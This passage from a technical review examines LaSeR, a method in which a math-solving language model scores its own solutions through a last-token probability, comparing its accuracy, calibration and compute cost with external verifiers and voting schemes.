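The ready-made verifiers were also at a disadvantage because they had learned from other models' solutions. For the conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues therefore trained their own verifier. They started from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, as LaSeR had, and trained it as an outcome reward model on 500,000 solutions that the finished LaSeR model wrote to the DeepMath questions. LaSeR's own training used a similar number of solutions, 512,000 (500 steps with 1,024 solutions each).

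| Judge of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's solutions | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 86.8 | 79.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Matched 7B reward model | 85.9 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Last-token score | 87.2 | 79.7 | 64.6 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 |

The matched reward model has the highest average. Like the last-token score, it beats a verifier ten times its size, even though it is separate from the solver. This suggests that much of LaSeR's advantage over ready-made verifiers comes from training on the solver's own solutions, and that any verifier of similar size could benefit equally from the same data. Zhuang and colleagues' comparison of their built-in verifier with external ones lacked a control like the matched reward model.

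A model that solves a problem may have little information about its own mistakes that a separate copy of the model couldn't get from the same text. The model computes the last-token score from hidden states that depend only on the text and the model's weights, and a copy given the same text can compute much the same states.

The matched model's lead of 1.3 points over the last-token score is too small to matter. It comes from the two AIME tests, mostly the 2024 one, where LaSeR marked only about half of the right solutions as correct. On the other three benchmarks, LaSeR is ahead by 1.3 to 1.6 points. After 200 steps of LaSeR training, the same solver had an F1 of 77.9 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 64.6 at the end of training. Yang and colleagues give results for five LaSeR-trained versions of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose average F1 ranges from 76.7 to 80.3. The differences in average F1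 between LaSeR, the matched model and the 72-billion-parameter verifier are no larger than that spread.

With LaSeR, a single model can solve problems and also judge answers about as accurately as a dedicated verifier of the same size. The argument for using LaSeR instead of that verifier therefore has to be that it needs less compute.

### Recognising hard questions

All of these F1 values pool solutions to different questions, so they partly reward a judge for recognising hard questions. The effect can be large even when few solutions are right, as on the AIME. Suppose a solver writes ten solutions to each of 30 competition problems, and a judge knows only how hard each problem is for this solver. It approves every solution to the four easy problems and rejects everything else:

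| Problems | Right solutions per problem | Verdict on all of them | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 9 of 10 | "Correct" | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 hard | 2 of 10 | "Incorrect" | 0 of 12 | 48 of 48 |
| 20 hopeless | 0 of 10 | "Incorrect" | – | 200 of 200 |

This judge approves 36 of the 48 right solutions and rejects 248 of the 252 wrong ones. Its balanced F1 is 85, higher than any AIME result above, but its within-question AUROC is only 0.5.

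*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) argues that the standard tests of confidence, whether they measure calibration or discrimination, examine how it varies between questions, and it proposes a within-question measure instead. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of token confidence on five open models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. On all five models, each measure was worse at telling a right solution from a wrong one to the same question than at telling which of two questions the model solves more often. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question results were close to chance. These measures need no training, so the results don't carry over directly to the last-token score, but they show that a measure that compares questions well can easily be poor at comparing solutions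 to the same question.

Yang and colleagues measured the within-question AUROC of the last-token score, using 32 solutions per question from the LaSeR-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the 72-billion-parameter verifier.

One can put this number next to the pooled results. Take a right and a wrong solution from anywhere in a benchmark, and count a tie between the verdicts as half a success. If the judge is right about a share $a$ of the correct solutions and $b$ of the incorrect ones, it puts the pair in the right order with probability

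$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

This is the ordinary average of $a$ and $b$. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which can't be larger than the ordinary average, so it is a lower limit on the share of such pairs in the right order. The table shows this limit next to the within-question AUROC, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Last-token score, any pair (at least) | Last-token score, same question | 72B verifier, any pair (at least) | 72B verifier, same question |
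|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.2 | 72 | 86.8 | 77 |
| AMC23 | 79.7 | 68 | 79.4 | 73 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.6 | 77 | 71.0 | 71 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.7 | 74 | 71.4 | 60 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.7 | 67 | 75.5 | 65 |

On MATH500, the last-token score ranks the right answer above the wrong one in at least 87 percent of all pairs, but in only 72 percent of pairs from the same question. OlympiadBench shows a similar drop. Much of the score's accuracy across all pairs on these two benchmarks therefore probably comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. However, the same-question figure covers only questions that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Solutions to these questions may be harder to judge, which would explain some of the drop.

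The last-token score's within-question AUROC of 0.72 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the score does more than detect which questions are hard. Its lead over the large verifier is less certain, because the large verifier is better on MATH500 and AMC23, and the score's biggest leads are on the two AIME tests, which are very small.

The pooled results still matter to someone with a single answer, who benefits from a warning that the question is hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which studies a different confidence score, suggests how much controlling for difficulty can change a comparison. It estimates a model's confidence using records of earlier attempts. This estimate beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC overall, and by 0.05 when question difficulty was held constant.

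### Reading the score as a probability

The last-token score looks best on calibration. Yang and colleagues report these calibration errors for the solutions of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, where lower is better:

| Judge | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.346 | 0.384 | 0.194 | 0.251 |
| Last-token score | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.090 |

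An average error of 0.09 is low enough for the score to be useful as a rough probability. The large verifier's errors on the AIME are surprisingly large. About 15 percent of the solver's attempts on the 2025 test are right, so a judge that scored every solution 0 would have an error of about 0.15. The large verifier's error is 0.384, so it must have given many wrong solutions high scores.

But it isn't clear that its score was ever meant as a probability. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, with a loss such as

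$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(x, y_{\text{better}}) - s(x, y_{\text{worse}})\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so the training gives no reason for a score to match the chance that an answer is right. If the 72-billion-parameter verifier learned in this way, its calibration error depends largely on how someone converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and Yang and colleagues don't describe the conversion. The last-token score, by contrast, learned directly from targets of 0 and 1 on the same solver's solutions.

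A fairer test would first adjust both judges on a separate set of solutions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models to identify which of their answers can be trusted, and it adjusts every method with temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant fitted to separate data. The paper points out that this can correct the overall level of confidence but can't improve the ranking in a yes-or-no task. Adjusting the large verifier would therefore probably lower its calibration error a lot but leave its AUROC at 0.69.

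The last-token score might also benefit from an adjustment to correct for the equal weight its loss gives to right and wrong solutions. The measured errors don't show whether this weighting distorts the scores in practice, because they treat scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low.

### Solutions by other models

The solver's score also works on other models' solutions. Yang and colleagues used the LaSeR-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to score solutions by two models from the ordinary GRPO runs. Its average balanced F1 was 77.5 on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions and 69.2 on OctoThinker-3B's. The two models' own written self-checks had scored 49.2 and 51.0 on the same solutions.

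The 77.5 is nearly the same as the 77.6 that the judge gets on its own solutions. This is further evidence that the score depends on the text of a solution and not on hidden information about how the model produced it. However, both models descend from Qwen2.5-7B, so their solutions are probably similar.

The transfer to OctoThinker-3B, a Llama-family model, is weaker than it first appears. The judge's average of 69.2 on OctoThinker-3B's solutions seems to cover only the three benchmarks without the AIME, because the 51.0 for OctoThinker-3B's written self-check is the average over those three. On the same benchmarks, the judge averages 81.9 on its own solutions, almost 13 points higher. After LaSeR training, OctoThinker-3B grades its own solutions slightly better than the judge does, with an average of 72.5, although it has fewer than half as many parameters and solves far fewer problems.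 The solutions in the two tests come from different training runs, but this result and the one from the matched reward model both suggest that experience with a particular solver's style matters about as much as the judge's size.

### Tests on larger and newer models

A brief literature search found no independent replication of these results and no test of LaSeR on a model with more than 7 billion parameters, though either may exist. The newest model that Yang and colleagues trained is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They trained it on general reasoning questions, where the score was clearly less accurate than in mathematics.

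The closest evidence for larger models comes from Zhuang and colleagues, whose one-token verifier still improved voting for a solver with 32 billion parameters. But their method is different, and their main comparison doesn't include LaSeR or provide an F1 or AUROC to compare with LaSeR's.

Gao and colleagues tested a more similar kind of training on four newer but small models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. After the model has reasoned about a multiple-choice question, they read its next-token probabilities for the options and train them with a squared-error loss. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, all four models ranked their answers by reliability better after this training than after GRPO. When the models checked proposed answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the ranking could improve while the share of correct verdicts fell.

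Zhou and colleagues give slight support for reading the score at the end. In their newer models, token confidence early in a solution already reflected how hard the question was, while the weaker signal of whether the solution was correct appeared mostly near the end.

At the same accuracy, the score's rejections would also be less reliable for a stronger solver. On MATH500, the LaSeR-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B approves about 92 percent of its right solutions and rejects about 83 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose these rates stayed the same for a solver that gets 98 percent of its problems right. Out of 1,000 solutions, the score would reject about 17 of the 20 wrong ones and about 83 of the 980 right ones. The balanced F1 would still be 87, but five out of six rejected solutions would be right.

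## Costs and gains against external verifiers

A separate verifier the same size as the solver judges solutions about as accurately as the last-token score, so the choice between them depends largely on how much computation each needs. Computation used for judging could instead generate more attempts, which usually improve majority voting without any judge.

### The arithmetic for one question

A common rule of thumb is that a language model needs two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose a solver with 7 billion parameters writes 32 solutions of 4,000 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in total. This takes

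$$2 \times 7\times10^{9} \times 128{,}000 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs}$$

The table shows how much each judge would add to the total. The last column gives the number of solutions the solver could write for the same total without a judge.

| Judge | Tokens per solution | FLOPs | Share of generation | Solutions for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token score | 1 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.025% | 32 |
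| 1.5B discriminative verifier | 4,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 21% | 39 |
| Second pass by the solver | 4,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 100% | 64 |
| 7B generative verifier, writing 2,000 tokens | 6,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 150% | 80 |
| 72B discriminative verifier | 4,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,030% | 361 |

The rule leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text. For a model shaped like Qwen2.5-7B, attention adds only about 6 percent at 4,000 tokens.

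To justify its computation, the 72-billion-parameter verifier has to be more accurate with 32 solutions than a plain majority vote is with 361. The last-token score only has to improve on a majority vote among the same 32, so even a small gain in accuracy makes it worthwhile. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier takes more than 800 times as much computation as the last-token score, but replacing it with the score would reduce total computation by only 18 percent, because generating the solutions accounts for most of the total.

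### Reading is faster than writing

Montgomery and colleagues measured a larger solver, with 32 billion parameters, on the 2025 AIME. Writing 32 solutions to a problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on average, and scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier added 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2.0 percent. This share is much smaller than the 21 percent above mainly because the solver is 21 times as large as its verifier, compared with about five times in the earlier case. The verifier also processes less text, because Montgomery and colleagues delete the solver's reasoning and keep only the final write-up.

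They also timed each stage, in seconds per problem, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The generative verifier checks every solution twice.

| Stage | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 32 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 273 | 448 | 1,434 | 5,514 |
| Discriminative verifier | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1.66 | 6.65 |
| Generative verifier | 552 | 993 | 3,424 | 13,161 |

For 32 solutions, the discriminative verifier adds 2 percent to the FLOPs but only 0.1 percent to the time. A model has to write its tokens one after another, and the GPU spends much of that time moving data instead of calculating. But it can read all the tokens of a finished text at once. Dividing the FLOPs by the times shows that the GPU did about 18 times as many operations per second when reading as when writing.

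If that ratio held for the 7-billion-parameter example, a second pass by the solver would take about 6 percent as long as generation, and the 72-billion-parameter verifier would take a little over half as long. These are rough estimates, because the ratio depends on the models and on how busy the GPU is. A service that fills its GPUs with requests from many users generates text more efficiently, so its relative times should be closer to what the FLOP counts predict.

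The last-token score saves almost no time compared with a small discriminative verifier. The 32-billion-parameter solver took 273 seconds to generate each solution of roughly 10,000 tokens, so one extra token would take about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the verifier. Both times are negligible compared with the time needed to generate the solution.

Other methods take about as little compute. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier with a single transformer layer, which processes the solver's hidden states for the final answers of all the solutions together. With 16 solutions, it takes 0.006 seconds, while GenSelect, in which a language model writes out its reasoning and picks the best solution, takes about 130 seconds. A version of the small verifier also scores intermediate answers, so the software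 can stop generating once one scores high enough. Kim and colleagues report that this reached the same accuracy as their baselines in less than half the time. The last-token score can't save time this way because it is available only after a solution has ended.

### What a verifier adds to a vote

Montgomery and colleagues compared five ways of choosing an answer on four benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of each method in percent. Every method except the single attempt used 32 solutions per problem.

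| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Pessimistic verification takes the average score of the solutions that share an answer and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them. If $n_a$ of the $N$ solutions give answer $a$ and their average score is $\bar r_a$, the method picks the answer with the largest value of

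$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Montgomery and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With 32 solutions, an answer that occurs only once loses 0.87 points, while an answer that occurs 15 times loses 0.11. A lone solution with a score of 0.95 therefore ends up at 0.08, below the 0.49 of a group of 15 with an average score of 0.6.

Best-of-N has no such protection. Suppose that 2 percent of wrong solutions score higher than every right one. The chance that at least one wrong solution beats all the right ones is then 28 percent if 16 of 32 solutions are wrong, and 73 percent if 64 of 128 are wrong. In a weighted vote with scores between 0 and 1, such a solution adds at most one vote to its answer. On the 2024 AIME, best-of-N accuracy soon stopped improving as the number of solutions grew, and even fell. Weighted voting and pessimistic verification stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of majority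 voting with anywhere from 2 to 128 solutions.

The gains from weighted voting in the table are modest, at 0.5 to 2.2 points, but the method requires only 2 percent more computation. Using that 2 percent for generation instead would produce less than one additional solution.

A verifier larger than the solver is harder to justify. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter solver. The table gives their estimate of the computation for each MATH problem, in trillions of FLOPs, and the accuracy in percent. The last column averages their results on four other benchmarks covering olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

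| Method | Computation | MATH | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 5 solutions | 9.1 | 75.2 | 47.5 |
| Majority voting, 25 solutions | 44.6 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Weighted voting, 5 solutions | 52.0 | 78.0 | 48.7 |
| Weighted voting, 25 solutions | 253.1 | 80.5 | 54.2 |

With 25 solutions, the verifier takes almost five times as much computation as the solver. It is therefore fairer to compare weighted voting over 5 solutions with majority voting over 25, which takes about the same computation. Weighted voting with the verifier scores 1.5 points higher on MATH but 2.5 points lower on average on the other benchmarks, where the computation would be better used to generate more solutions. The verifier was trained on data from MATH problems, so it is probably most accurate on those.

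If the solver's last-token score were as accurate as this verifier, it would give the last row's accuracy for roughly the second row's compute. But a 1.5-billion-parameter solver may not be able to learn to score its solutions that well. The smallest solver that Yang and colleagues tested, with 3 billion parameters, judged its own work less accurately than the 72-billion-parameter verifier did.

### When written checks pay

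A generative verifier can use more computation than the solver. Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters, the same as their solver. Checking each of 32 solutions once took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, over 50 percent more than writing them. Writing and checking the solutions therefore took about two and a half times as much computation as majority voting alone.

With one check per solution, the generative verifier never outperformed the discriminative one at equal compute, even with 128 solutions. With two checks per solution, it began to outperform it at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem. That is enough compute for about 34 solutions with the discriminative verifier, but only 8 or 9 with two written checks each. Measured in time on one GPU, the threshold was 22.5 minutes. Montgomery and colleagues note that the threshold depends on the solver, the verifier and the problems.

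At smaller budgets, the discriminative verifier led by 6.1 points with 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5 points with 10¹⁶. The paper's most prominent figure, a 15.3-point lead on the 2025 AIME, is for a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the timings above, that is enough time for about 17 solutions with the discriminative verifier, but only one or two with the generative verifier if it writes two checks of each. With so few solutions, a verifier has little to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when the generative verifier had time for four solutions, the lead fell to 2.8 points. The 15.3-point lead therefore mostly reflects the value of making several attempts, and is weak evidence of which verifier judges better.

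Written checks become more attractive at large computation budgets because additional solutions help less and less. If a solver usually makes the same mistake on a problem, sampling more solutions makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, whereas a careful check might find the mistake. But Montgomery and colleagues report that *When to Solve, When to Verify* (Singhi and colleagues, 2025) found that generative verification needed up to 8 times as much computation to match majority voting, and was only slightly better even with 128 times as much.

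### LaSeR's gains from weighted voting

Yang and colleagues tested the last-token score as a voting weight on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, with 2 to 32 solutions per problem. They conclude that the weighting is highly effective. However, they show the results only as curves, without a table of accuracies. The axes of the plots still limit how large the gains can be. These are their approximate ranges, in percent:

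| Solver | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 50–64 | 16–28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80–86 | 44–51 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 83–88 | 48–55 |

Each range covers three curves: majority voting after GRPO, majority voting after LaSeR, and weighted voting after LaSeR. For the two larger solvers, the ranges are 5 to 7 points wide, and part of that width comes from increasing the number of solutions from 2 to 32. The gain from weighting alone must therefore be smaller, perhaps a few points at most. The solvers are small, and both benchmarks are mostly too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, so the gain for a frontier model could be quite different.

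The score should be especially useful when there are only two solutions. If their answers differ, majority voting comes down to a random pick, so on average it does no better than a single attempt. When one of the two is right, the last-token score of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B is higher for the correct one about 72 percent of the time on MATH500 and 67 percent on OlympiadBench, based on its within-question AUROC.

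The plots don't include votes weighted by an external verifier, which would be the most direct comparison. Weighted voting depends on how well a judge ranks solutions to the same question. Yang and colleagues measured that only for the last-token score and the 72-billion-parameter verifier, so it is unclear whether the score would improve a vote more than the 7-billion-parameter verifier they trained on the solver's own solutions would. The closest evidence is that Zhuang and colleagues' one-token verifier beat ready-made verifiers in voting.

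Outside mathematics, the gain was small. Yang and colleagues sampled four solutions per question from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on general reasoning. Their chart shows 66.5 and 67.1 percent for MMLU-Pro, and 44.4 and 46.0 percent for GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The labels are unclear, but the first number in each pair is most likely for majority voting after GRPO and the second for weighted voting after LaSeR. The difference on GPQA-Diamond would be three of its 198 questions.

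### Training, memory and access

A separate verifier needs its own training run, in addition to the compute it uses when grading. Yang and colleagues generated 500,000 solutions to train theirs, and Montgomery and colleagues used 11,420 problems with ten solutions each. If a developer is already training a solver with reinforcement learning, the last-token score adds almost nothing to the training, because it uses the same solutions, rewards and pass through the model.

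However, an external verifier can serve several solvers. The one by Montgomery and colleagues was trained on solutions from ten models, and it improved voting for solvers with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The last-token score is part of a particular solver, so a developer who replaces the solver has to train the score again. LaSeR-trained models can grade other models' solutions, but they must then process the whole text like any other verifier, so they lose their computational advantage.

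A separate verifier also takes up memory, while the last-token score needs no additional weights. At two bytes per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier needs 3 gigabytes, which fits easily alongside most solvers. A 72-billion-parameter verifier needs 144 gigabytes, more than a single H100 has.

The method needs only one extra token, but the released software so far runs the solver over its finished solutions a second time. In the example above, this raises the compute for scoring from 0.025 percent of that for generation to about 100 percent, which is more than a small external verifier would need. The second pass should still be much faster than generation because it only reads existing text. Yang and colleagues invite others to contribute the changes to vLLM that would make the second pass unnecessary. Software that kept the solver's key-value cache after the last token could avoid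 most of the repeated work.

Someone who uses a model through a commercial interface may not be able to get the score at all. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public interfaces of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't return token log-probabilities, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The marker would rarely be among those 20, because it is meant to stay very unlikely even after a correct solution. An interface would also have to report probabilities for the position after the end-of-sequence token, where generation normally stops.

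These limits apply to customers, not to the companies that run the models. A company could train the score into its own model and return it as a single number with each answer. Customers usually can't do this, because it requires changing the model's weights.

### Zero tokens or many

Yang and colleagues propose two variants of the score for future work and report no accuracy for either. The first reads the marker's probability one position earlier, which needs no extra token, but the model might generate the marker and keep writing. Skipping that token would save only 0.025 percent of the computation in the example. The greater benefit might be practical, since the serving software already computes the probabilities at that position and would only have to return one more of them.

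The second variant spends more computation in the hope of a better judgement. The software appends the marker several times and adds up its log-probabilities over $M$ positions:

$$r_s = \beta_v \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x, y, \underbrace{z_c, \ldots, z_c}_{m-1}) - M\beta_v c_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

With $M = 1$ this is the ordinary score. With $M = 50$ it would add about 1.3 percent to the compute needed for generation, far less than the small verifier in the example adds. The additional positions would give the model more computation before its final judgement, without any written reasoning.

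The formula would probably need some adjustment. It uses the same constant $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at every position, but language models tend to repeat earlier text, so the marker may be much more likely after it has appeared. If so, each position would need its own constant. The target of 1 also applies to the whole sum, so with $\beta_v = 0.1$ and 50 positions, the marker's log-probability would have to rise by an average of only 0.2 per position. Random variation could easily hide such a small change unless the variation mostly cancels out over the sum.

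Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of filler text before a verdict made no significant difference to voting, which is a reason for modest expectations. However, their model had not been trained to use the extra positions, and LaSeR could provide that training.

### External judges that read probabilities

External verifiers can also use token probabilities, which helps avoid the ties that whole-number grades often produce. The method of Kwok and colleagues, which needs no special training, averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives grade 15 a probability of 0.6 and grade 16 a probability of 0.4, the score is 15.4.

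LLM-as-a-Verifier reads two attempts at a task together and grades each on a 20-level scale. To reduce noise, it repeats each comparison and uses several criteria, such as whether the attempt meets the requirements and whether its logs contain errors. A tournament then selects the best attempt.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 100 comparisons of one correct and one incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. With whole-number grades from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging the same five grades, weighted by the model's probability for each, removed the ties, and the correct attempt won 69 times. With 20 grades instead of five, it won 77 times. Breaking the original ties by coin flip would have given about 56 wins, so the probabilities contained useful information.

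The main experiments use newer models and harder tasks than Yang and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 use a computer's command line, those in SWE-bench Verified involve real software bugs, and those in MedAgentBench involve simulated patient records.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
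| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 each by 3 models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| MedAgentBench | 5 by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | Not given |

The verifier achieves 38 percent of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench, which is only about three of the 89 tasks, and 25 percent on SWE-bench. The best of the three models solved 76.8 percent of SWE-bench alone, and combining them added 1.4 points. Still, majority voting helps little on software tasks like these, and Yang and colleagues didn't test LaSeR on similar tasks.

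This form of judging takes much more computation than the last-token score. The standard settings use three criteria and eight repetitions, so each pair is evaluated 24 times. Five attempts form up to 10 pairs, so choosing among them can take 240 evaluations, and the verifier reads two long records of an agent's work for each one.

However, a small fraction of the possible comparisons gives most of the benefit. In a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt solved 52.6 percent of tasks. The tournament by Singh and colleagues reached 64.6 percent with 1,400 comparisons over the whole benchmark. Kwok and colleagues' tournament reached 66.2 percent with 4,723, and comparing every pair reached 67.4 percent with 13,111.

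Kwok and colleagues also suggest a way to use models whose probabilities users can't see. GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of two attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads it and supplies the probabilities for the grades. With one evaluation per pair, the combination picked the correct attempt 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades. But those grades tied in 10.9 percent of cases, and the comparison counts every tie as a failure. If a coin flip decided the ties, GPT-5.5 alone would be right about 80.4 percent of the time. With 16 evaluations, the same correction gives 81.6 percent for GPT-5.5 alone and 81.2 percent for the combination. The second model therefore seems to help only by breaking ties.

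### Choosing a judge

For a developer about to train a solver on problems with checkable answers, the last-token score is the obvious first choice. It adds little compute to training and almost none to each answer, and it seems to do little harm to the solver. Even a one-point gain in voting accuracy would justify the extra compute.

If the solver is already trained, adding the score requires extra training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this could take 200 steps, the length of LaSeR's second warm-up phase, with 1,024 solutions per step. If each solution has 4,000 tokens and training on the solutions takes four times as much computation as writing them, writing and training together take about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Compared with a ready-made 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the score saves 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs on each question with 32 solutions, so it would take about 150,000 questions to offset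 the extra training. For smaller workloads, the external verifier uses less computation overall and is the better choice, provided that it judges this solver's work well enough.

A very large discriminative verifier makes sense mainly for problems close to its training data, when additional attempts no longer help. Written checks and comparisons suit tasks where each attempt takes a lot of compute and answers can't be chosen by vote, such as software repair. They are also among the few options for customers of commercial models whose interfaces don't provide token probabilities.

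A developer can also combine a judge that uses little compute with one that uses more. In the 7-billion-parameter example, written checks of all 32 solutions add 150 percent to the compute used for generation. If the developer first used the last-token score to pick the four highest-scoring solutions, checking only those would add 19 percent, about as much as the small discriminative verifier adds. Yang and colleagues don't test this combination, and it would fail whenever the score ranked every correct solution below the top four.

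## Where the score misleads

Yang and colleagues found that the last-token score is weak outside mathematics, can reject many right answers to hard problems, and tends to favour short solutions. They did not test two other likely weaknesses. A model that misunderstands a question may misjudge its answer for the same reason, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. The evidence on both comes from other kinds of self-check and from ordinary reinforcement learning, so it applies to the last-token score only by analogy.

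### Outside mathematics

The score predicted correctness much less accurately when Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning questions. Its within-question AUROC was 0.61 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and 0.58 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with an average of 0.72 for their 7-billion-parameter mathematics solver.

They suggest two reasons. The model is worse at general reasoning than at mathematics, which limits how well it can judge its own answers. The training labels were also noisy, because a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters graded the answers.

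Random grading errors alone shouldn't ruin the ranking. If the grader mislabels 15 percent of solutions at random, a score trained with squared error would tend towards 0.85 for solutions that are certainly right and 0.15 for those that are certainly wrong, which is still the right order. Such errors mainly slow learning. Systematic errors do more damage. If the grader rejects right answers in an unusual format, the model learns to give them low scores too. Training on general questions with an exact answer key would show how much of the problem comes from the grader.

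Lucky guesses may also contribute, though Yang and colleagues don't mention them. Suppose a solver works out the right answer to a four-option question in 20 percent of its attempts and guesses in the rest. It is right 40 percent of the time, but half of its right solutions are guesses that look just like the wrong ones. If a judge scores a worked-out solution higher than a wrong one 72 percent of the time, and a lucky guess higher than a wrong one 50 percent of the time, its AUROC is 0.61. Guesses are right more often on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has ten, and this fits the lower AUROC on GPQA-Diamond.

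Some subjects are also harder to check than others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models write out checks of solutions on nine benchmarks. Checking improved results more in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in science, social science and common-sense questions. A model can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but checking a fact about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

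Weighted voting with four solutions still brought a small gain on both general benchmarks. Even a weak score can help with so few solutions, because two-two ties are common and any score better than chance tends to break them correctly. But some of the gain could also come from differences between the LaSeR-trained and GRPO-trained models.

### Hard problems with few right solutions

On the 2024 AIME, the LaSeR-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solves 19.1 percent of the problems on an average attempt. The score's balanced F1 is 64.6, its lowest on any benchmark, and its plain accuracy is 87.2 percent. Together, these figures imply that the score accepts about 49 percent of the right solutions and rejects about 96 percent of the wrong ones. Among 960 solutions (32 for each of 30 problems), it would accept about 89 of the 183 right ones and 29 of the 777 wrong ones, so about three quarters of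 the accepted solutions would be right, but about half of all the right solutions would be rejected.

The score still ranks solutions well on this test, where its within-question AUROC of 0.77 is the highest on any of the five benchmarks. The problem is therefore mostly the cut-off of 0.5. Because training gave right and wrong solutions equal total weight, a solution should score above 0.5 only if its chance of being right exceeds the share of right solutions in the training data. That share is roughly 55 to 75 percent for this solver, judging by Yang and colleagues' plots, and few solutions to very hard problems have so high a chance of being right. Suppose the solver gets a problem right one time in five, and a solution has features five times as common in right solutions as in wrong ones. Its odds of being right rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a chance of 56 percent, which could still be too low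 for a score above 0.5.

A developer can fix this by choosing a lower cut-off, and voting doesn't need one at all.

A single problem can also change the figure of 64.6 substantially. If the solver always gets one problem right, its 32 solutions to that problem make up 17 percent of all the correct ones. Approving them instead of rejecting them would raise the F1 from about 65 to 78. Other LaSeR-trained versions of the same solver score as high as 79. A version trained for the full 500 steps without mixing the score into the advantages gets 63.3, so the mixing probably isn't the cause of the low figure.

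### Short solutions score higher

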